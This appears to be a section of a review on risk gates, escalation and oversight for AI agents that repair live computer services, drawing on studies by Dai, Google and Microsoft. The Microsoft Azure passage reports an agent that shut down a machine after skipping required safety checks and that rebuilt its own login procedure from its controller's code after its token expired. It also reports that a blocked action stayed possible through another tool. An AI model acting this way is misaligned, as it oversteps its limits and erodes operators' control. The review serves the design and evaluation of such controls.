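Outside software can also help an agent that doesn't realise it is stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks with obstacles, such as a locked folder, that only a person could remove. Adding a tool for calling a person cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. For that model, a rule-based monitor detected signs of an obstacle and prompted a review of the remaining work, and the share of tasks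 solved once the obstacle was gone rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

For actions that can do serious damage, the evidence supports an outside gate that lets the agent add reviews when it is unsure but never skip a required one, however confident it is. In the restart example at $\lambda=1$, paging the engineer unnecessarily loses 500 dollars, while paging gains 1,300 dollars if the restart really works only 80 percent of the time. The gain from one justified page therefore exceeds the loss from two unnecessary ones, as long as the extra requests don't leave the engineer too tired to catch the bad restarts.

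## Gates built and tested in computer operations

Researchers have rarely tested a repair agent that was free to change a live service. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen gave advice, six could also choose what evidence to collect, and only two could make changes. One of those two was tested in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other on a set of benchmarks. Neither had a controlled comparison of recoveries and side effects in production. Most evidence about gates in operations therefore comes from test systems and from companies describing their own products.

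### From a fault to a decision

The microservice gate that Dai and colleagues published in July 2026 estimates several of the quantities in the objective. It receives another program's diagnosis of the fault, measurements from the affected services, and details such as how important the service is and how busy the on-call engineers are. For each possible repair, it estimates three risks, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

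The gate calculates the blast radius using a map of which services call each other. It estimates the probability that each service will show unusual delays, errors or load within 60 seconds of the repair, then averages these probabilities over all services. In an application with 41 services, a blast radius of 0.5 means the repair is expected to disturb about 20 of them. The average weights every service equally, so disturbing payments counts no more than disturbing product recommendations.

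Irreversibility is one minus the estimated probability of undoing the repair in time, based on past attempts.

The third risk is uncertainty. Five models, each fitted to a different sample of past incidents, predict whether the repair will resolve the fault, resolve it partly or fail. If $f_m$ stands for the three probabilities from model $m$, and $\bar f$ for their average over the five models, the uncertainty is

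$$u=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert$$

If three models assign a probability of 1 to a restart working and two assign a probability of 0, $u$ is 0.68. If all five agree, $u$ is zero, even when all five are wrong.

Each risk has its own limit, which varies with the situation, and the gate rejects any repair that exceeds even one limit. Low risks therefore can't offset a severe one, as they can in AURA's averaged score. But the gate also rejects some repairs with little expected harm, such as an irreversible change to a service that nobody else uses.

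The gate ranks the remaining repairs by

$$Q=0.6\,\hat p+0.4\,\tilde Q$$

To get the probability of success $\hat p$, it finds the eight most similar past incidents, predicts from each how likely the repair is to work now, and weights closer matches more heavily. The second score, $\tilde Q$, comes from a policy that Dai and colleagues trained on recorded decisions as a constrained Markov decision process. The training lowers the scores of actions that seldom appear in the records, because the estimates of their value are mostly guesswork.

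The gate carries out the best remaining repair only if doing so has a higher value than asking a person. The value of asking depends on the engineers' workload, how important the service is, how central it is to the application, the severity of the incident and confidence in the diagnosis. If no repair passes the limits, the gate pages someone or waits for more evidence.

This gate is more likely to ask a person when the service is important. That makes sense if importance mainly raises the damage from a bad repair. But importance also raises the harm from each minute of delay, which strengthens the case for acting at once, as in the restart example. A gate that measures benefit by the probability of success can't account for the harm from delay.

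### The payment service, step by step

Dai and colleagues describe how the gate handles one incident. A network fault cuts off the payment service, the diagnosis has a confidence of 0.72, and the engineers' workload is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A runbook, which prescribes a standard repair for each type of fault, would restart the service.

| Repair | Blast radius | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Decision |
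|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.38 | rejected |
| Drain its connections | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 | carried out |

The gate rejects the restart because its irreversibility exceeds the limit of 0.55. Draining the connections is within all three limits and has a higher value than asking, which scores 0.38, so the gate allows it and the incident ends in 52 seconds. A version of the gate with a fixed threshold for asking would have paged an engineer.

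The restart missed the limit by only 0.04, and there are no figures on how accurate the reversibility estimates are. The blast radius of 0.52 is also puzzling, because by the published formula it corresponds to about 21 of the 41 services, but the restart supposedly threatened six. Dai and colleagues don't report whether the restart would have done any damage.

### The test on a ticket-booking system

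The test used Train Ticket, a sample booking application with 41 services. Dai and colleagues injected 11 types of fault, such as full memory, lost network packets and wrong clocks, into one service at a time. They collected 8,320 decision records from 1,664 faults and kept 15 percent for the final test. The gate could choose one of 12 repairs with preset risk profiles, escalate, wait or do nothing.

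It learned from the decisions of a simulated operator, who usually picked a suitable repair but chose at random a quarter of the time. The operator escalated more often when the diagnosis was doubtful and the engineers were busy.

| Method | Faults resolved | False remediation | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
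| Gate with a fixed threshold for asking | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full gate | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

A false remediation is a repair that fails or makes things worse. A restart that changes nothing counts the same as one that corrupts payments, so the false remediation rate doesn't measure harm as the objective defines it.

The resolved faults include those that people resolved after the gate escalated them, but Dai and colleagues don't say how many. If people resolved every case they received, the agent resolved 66 percent of the faults it handled itself, a lower rate than the runbook's. If people resolved four in five, the agent's rate was about 78 percent, slightly higher than the runbook's.

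The recovery times also suggest the simulated people responded very quickly. The full gate's average was 126, apparently in seconds, compared with 138 for the runbook. If every escalated case had waited the five minutes Google gives its engineers to acknowledge a page, those waits would account for 110 of the 126 seconds. The remaining time would average 26 seconds for each case that wasn't escalated, half the time the payment incident took.

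### Fewer mistakes or fewer attempts

The gate's false remediation rate is 39 percent lower than the runbook's, but the gate also hands over more than a third of its cases. Dai and colleagues don't specify whether 11.2 percent is a share of all cases or only of the repairs that the agent carried out, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better choices.

If the gate's 11.2 percent rate of bad repairs is a share of all cases, escalating cases at random would do nearly as well. A runbook that sent a random 36.5 percent of its cases to people who never made a bad repair would have a rate of 18.3 × 0.635, or 11.6 percent. If 11.2 percent is instead a share of the repairs carried out, random escalation would leave the runbook's rate at 18.3 percent, and the gate's choices would be much better than random.

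The same comparison is possible for the other risk limits in the test. The figures in the last column again depend on the assumption that the rates are shares of all cases.

| Limit on false remediation | Sent to a person | Faults resolved | False remediation, gate | False remediation, runbook with the same share escalated at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 78.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
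| 5% | 48.2% | 80.3% | 7.8% | 9.5% |

On this reading, the gate is worse than the random rule at the loosest limit and clearly better only at the strictest.

Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in a comparison that adjusted five methods so that each sent about 34 percent of cases to a person. The full gate then had a false remediation rate of 11.4 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the gate with a fixed threshold and 13.8 to 14.8 percent for three other learned policies. This is the best evidence that the full gate makes better choices. However, the difference between the full gate and the fixed-threshold gate is about 34 of the 1,248 test decisions. Those decisions come from only about 250 faults, so a different set of faults might give a noticeably different result.

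The test gives weaker evidence that keeping the three risks separate works better than combining them. Combining them into a single number raised the false remediation rate from 11.2 to 15.2 percent, but it also reduced the escalation rate from 36.5 to 15.2 percent. The comparison at equal escalation rates leaves out the single-number version, so the extra false remediations may simply come from asking a person less often.

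The gate still worked fairly well when some diagnoses were wrong. Replacing 30 percent of the diagnoses with random ones raised its rate from 11.2 to 15.1 percent.

### The limit that the gate exceeded

Dai and colleagues call the limit a hard requirement, but the rate exceeded it in both cases, at 11.2 percent with a limit of 10 percent and 7.8 percent with a limit of 5 percent. Their training controls the average rate only on recorded decisions. They acknowledge that the rate in use can exceed the limit by the error in the learned scores plus the sampling error. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify in practice whether the records cover the situations that will arise.

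An operator can correct for this by measuring the rate on separate incidents and adjusting the setting. Based on interpolation between the published results, a setting of about 8 percent should give an actual rate of 10 percent. For an actual rate of 5 percent, the setting would need to be close to 1 percent, far outside the tested range. Conformal risk control, which G-CARB uses, makes this correction systematically, as long as new incidents resemble the recorded ones.

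### Asking less when engineers are busy

When the engineers' workload rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the full gate's escalation rate fell from 27.8 to 2.8 percent, and the rate for the version with a fixed threshold fell from 37.1 to 7.2 percent. Dai and colleagues present the full gate's drop as saving attention for the cases that need it, and say that the fixed-threshold version barely responds to workload. Since both rates fell by similar amounts, most of the drop must come from something other than the threshold, perhaps the learned policy, which also receives the workload as an input.

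An agent should ask less often when other requests are waiting, since each page is then a greater burden. But in the restart example, when asking became more of a burden, cautious organisations left the fault alone rather than restarting the service without review. Dai and colleagues don't report, for each workload, how often their gate waited or did nothing, or how many of its repairs failed. The overall average could therefore hide a higher false remediation rate in busy periods. If a tenth of cases arise in busy periods and the rate is 18 percent then, the average is still 11.2 percent as long as the rate is 10.4 percent the rest of the time.

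The gate may have learned to ask less often, but for the wrong reason. It was trained to decide when to escalate using repairs that the simulated operator carried out, each labelled by whether it failed. These labels do not include the cost of an engineer's time. The simulated operator carried out fewer of the doubtful repairs when engineers were busy, so the repairs it made then were probably safer. A model fitted to these records could wrongly treat a heavy workload as making repairs safer.

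The opposite is more likely in real operations, because engineers are often busiest when many things are failing at once and faults are hardest to tell apart.

### Google's control plane

Google sets out five levels of autonomy instead of a formula. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, software investigates and suggests a cause. At level 2, it can also carry out a repair after a person approves it. At level 3, it acts alone in specific, well-understood situations. A level 4 system would handle whole incidents, trying other repairs if the first one failed. AI Operator, the agent that investigates alerts and chooses a repair, works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents.

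AI Operator can't change anything directly. It sends each proposal to Actus, a separate control plane. Actus turns the proposal into an exact plan and does a dry run to predict its effects without changing the live system. It also checks that the repair addresses an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action. The risk depends on the circumstances, so directing traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on an ordinary afternoon but dangerous at a regional peak.

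If an agent asks to act alone but the risk score is high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus downgrades the request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw level 3 permission everywhere.

Google reports that suggesting a likely cause to engineers cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 percent in a randomised comparison. Dashboards that gather the evidence cut it by about 44 percent for the incidents they support. Both tools help people who then decide for themselves, so neither result shows how well the gate works. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but there are no figures on how many requests Actus downgraded, how many of those were harmless, or how many harmful ones it let through. The weights and thresholds behind the risk score aren't public either.

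An agent has to do well on past incidents before it gets more autonomy. Its repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the one in expert-checked records, down to the program and version. This measures agreement with engineers rather than benefit, because a different repair that would have worked equally well counts as wrong, while an unnecessary repair counts as correct if the engineers made it too.

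In the command-line tool from the simulated outage, engineers still approve every repair. Google Cloud expects this to change as confidence in the agents and their safety systems grows.

### Microsoft's Azure agent

Microsoft redesigned its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud services, after several mistakes. In one case the agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown.

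By the gate's formula, this was a bad decision even if the machine was probably idle. Suppose 2 percent of machines that pass three checks are still in use, and shutting down a machine in use does $10,000 of damage. The expected harm of the shutdown is then $200, while leaving an idle machine on for another hour costs perhaps $1, so the agent should have waited for the logging service to recover.

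The approval rules also didn't cover the method used for the shutdown. In another case, the agent's access token expired, so it read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and obtained a new token after a researcher completed the login. Because a gate governs only the actions that pass through it, Microsoft moved the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's code now runs in its own virtual machine, and a program outside it adds a short-lived credential to each approved request. Microsoft later found, however, that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another.

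For now the Azure agent follows fixed tiers: it can read freely, needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a guard that would score the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk actions run when the evidence is current. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of the design. The guard wouldn't score the action's benefit, so it would treat a restart that ends a major outage the same as one that fixes a minor error if their risk and evidence were the same.

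When Microsoft released the agent to all customers, it said its own teams ran more than 1,300 of these agents, which had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. It gave no error rates. If engineers approved every change in those incidents too, the total is little evidence of how the agent would perform alone.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that a group of agents in Microsoft's network operations resolves over 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories without a person. The system gains autonomy only after a sustained period of good results, measured by its success rate, its speed, and how often it undoes a repair or a person overrules it. It automatically loses autonomy in any category where too many repairs fail.

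Malik reports a false remediation rate below 5 percent, with no effect on customers. This rate covers only repairs that weren't needed, so it isn't comparable with the 11.2 percent for the microservice gate, which covers repairs that failed. Malik doesn't give the number of incidents or the thresholds for gaining and losing autonomy, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

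*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle several faults at once, which most tests leave out. Each run injects about 60 faults into a live test application over an hour, with around six active at a time. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and has to work out what is wrong from the alerts.

Their safety measure is the share of interventions that reach beyond the services affected by the incident or break an explicit rule:

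$$\text{intervention risk}=\frac{n_{\text{outside}}+n_{\text{forbidden}}}{n_{\text{carried out}}+n_{\text{forbidden}}}$$

If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them outside the affected services, and also attempts one forbidden action, its intervention risk is 3/11, or 27 percent. Attempting a forbidden action also halves the agent's overall score, even if the system blocks it, but no agent attempted one.

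Intervention risk measures where an action takes effect, not how much damage it does. To measure the damage, Tian and colleagues count the user requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds, then divide by the count from a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100 percent means users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

An agent can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. For example, an action can stay within the right services and still make them worse. With the model Kimi K2.5, an agent that makes a single plan each turn from retrieved measurements had an intervention risk of 1.5 percent, but its users had 51 percent more bad requests than with no agent. Another agent using the same model, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, had an intervention risk of 21.7 percent, but its users had 13 percent fewer bad requests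 than with no agent.

Of the 19 combinations of method and model, 7 did worse than no agent. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each result depends on a single no-agent run per application. Differences of a few points mean little. One method never changed anything in the system and so should have scored 100 percent, but it scored 92.8 with one model and 98.6 with the other.

The benefit of acting was also close to zero. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active. A simple runbook took 179 actions, of which four reached a fault that was later repaired. With such a low chance of success, a gate with accurate estimates would have stopped most of these actions. (Both language models were inexpensive ones, so stronger models might do better.)

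One agent repaired half of the faults in runs with five faults, 18 percent in runs with ten, and under 1 percent in the full runs. The shorter runs also gave it more time for each fault, so the number of faults explains only part of the difference. Still, tests with one fault at a time, like those of Dai and colleagues, may greatly overstate how often an agent would succeed when several services fail together. None of the benchmark's tools lets an agent page a person, so it tests the choice between acting and doing nothing but not the choice to ask.

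### Running a gate in shadow mode

These results suggest that an organisation could start testing its own gate in shadow mode, in which the gate records what it would do while people continue to make the decisions. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a paper on controlling company agents, recommends logging the agent's actions first, then running the gate in shadow mode and having reviewers examine every case where its decision differs from current practice.

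A short shadow run can find serious mistakes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that monitors a live agent's output for made-up text. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised a false alarm over star ratings, which repeat for good reason, and the same alarm would have returned every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. As with harms too rare to appear in the log, those 26 days show only, with 95 percent confidence, that false alarms occur on no more than about 11 percent of days. They also give no evidence that the program would detect a real problem.

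Shadow mode can't measure what the gate's action would have done when the engineers chose a different one. Suppose the gate would have restarted a service in 400 incidents. In 300 of them the engineers made the same restart, and 15 of those restarts did damage. In the other 100 they did something else, so the effect of a restart is unknown. The gate's restarts could therefore have done damage in anywhere from 15 to 115 of the 400 incidents, or 4 to 29 percent. The 100 untried restarts were probably riskier than average, because the engineers had some reason to avoid them. Trying them on a copy of the system would narrow the range.

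### Comparing gates at equal escalation rates

The next step is to replay the recorded incidents at many thresholds and plot harm, in dollars per incident, against the escalation rate. The harm total should include every incident, even those the gate did not let the agent handle. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can otherwise look more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or leaving unresolved work to operators.

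The plot should include two simple rules for comparison, one that always does nothing and one that follows the runbook but escalates a random share of incidents. A gate that is no better than the second rule isn't choosing well which cases to escalate.

The slope of the curve shows how many extra pages it takes to avoid each false remediation. In the results of Dai and colleagues, if the rates are shares of all cases, tightening the limit from 20 to 10 percent adds 18.1 pages per hundred cases and avoids 5 false remediations. That is 3.6 pages per false remediation avoided, or about 1,090 dollars at 300 dollars a page. Tightening the limit from 10 to 5 percent costs about 1,030 dollars per false remediation avoided. If a false remediation does 2,000 dollars of damage on average, both steps are worthwhile as long as the delay doesn't cost too much.

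Operators should compare two gates at the same escalation rate, and separately for quiet and busy periods, because a gate that stops escalating cases in busy periods can have the same average rate as one that doesn't. A replay also has to assume what share of errors reviewers catch. Tired reviewers catch fewer, so the operator should measure that share at the escalation rate the gate will produce. *VeriWeave Govern* suggests tracking the share of unnecessary reviews, queue delay, reviewer workload and the most common reasons for escalation.

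### Widening autonomy by action type

An organisation can then let the gate act alone on one type of action at a time. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Restarting one of a service's fifty copies meets these criteria, unlike restoring a database. The strongest production evidence they found is for Narya, which predicts failures and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. Its developers compared outcomes in production over fifteen months.

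Evidence that an action is safe builds up faster when the action is frequent. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 percent takes 300 or so actions without harm, which means a month at ten restarts a day but almost six years at one a week. Rare actions will therefore still need approval unless tests on a copy of the system can supply the missing evidence.

Autonomy should also be easy to lose. Suppose a 2 percent failure rate is acceptable for some action, and the operator withdraws permission if two or more of the last 20 attempts failed. An agent with a true failure rate of 2 percent has about a 6 percent chance of triggering this rule in any given 20 attempts, while one whose rate has risen to 20 percent has a 93 percent chance. If an agent is wrongly demoted, the operator gets some extra pages until someone has checked it.

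Zhao and colleagues would also return an agent to shadow mode when its tools, the available measurements or the kinds of incident change substantially. The operator can limit this to the affected actions. For example, after a new payment program is introduced, the agent can continue to clear caches without paging an engineer.
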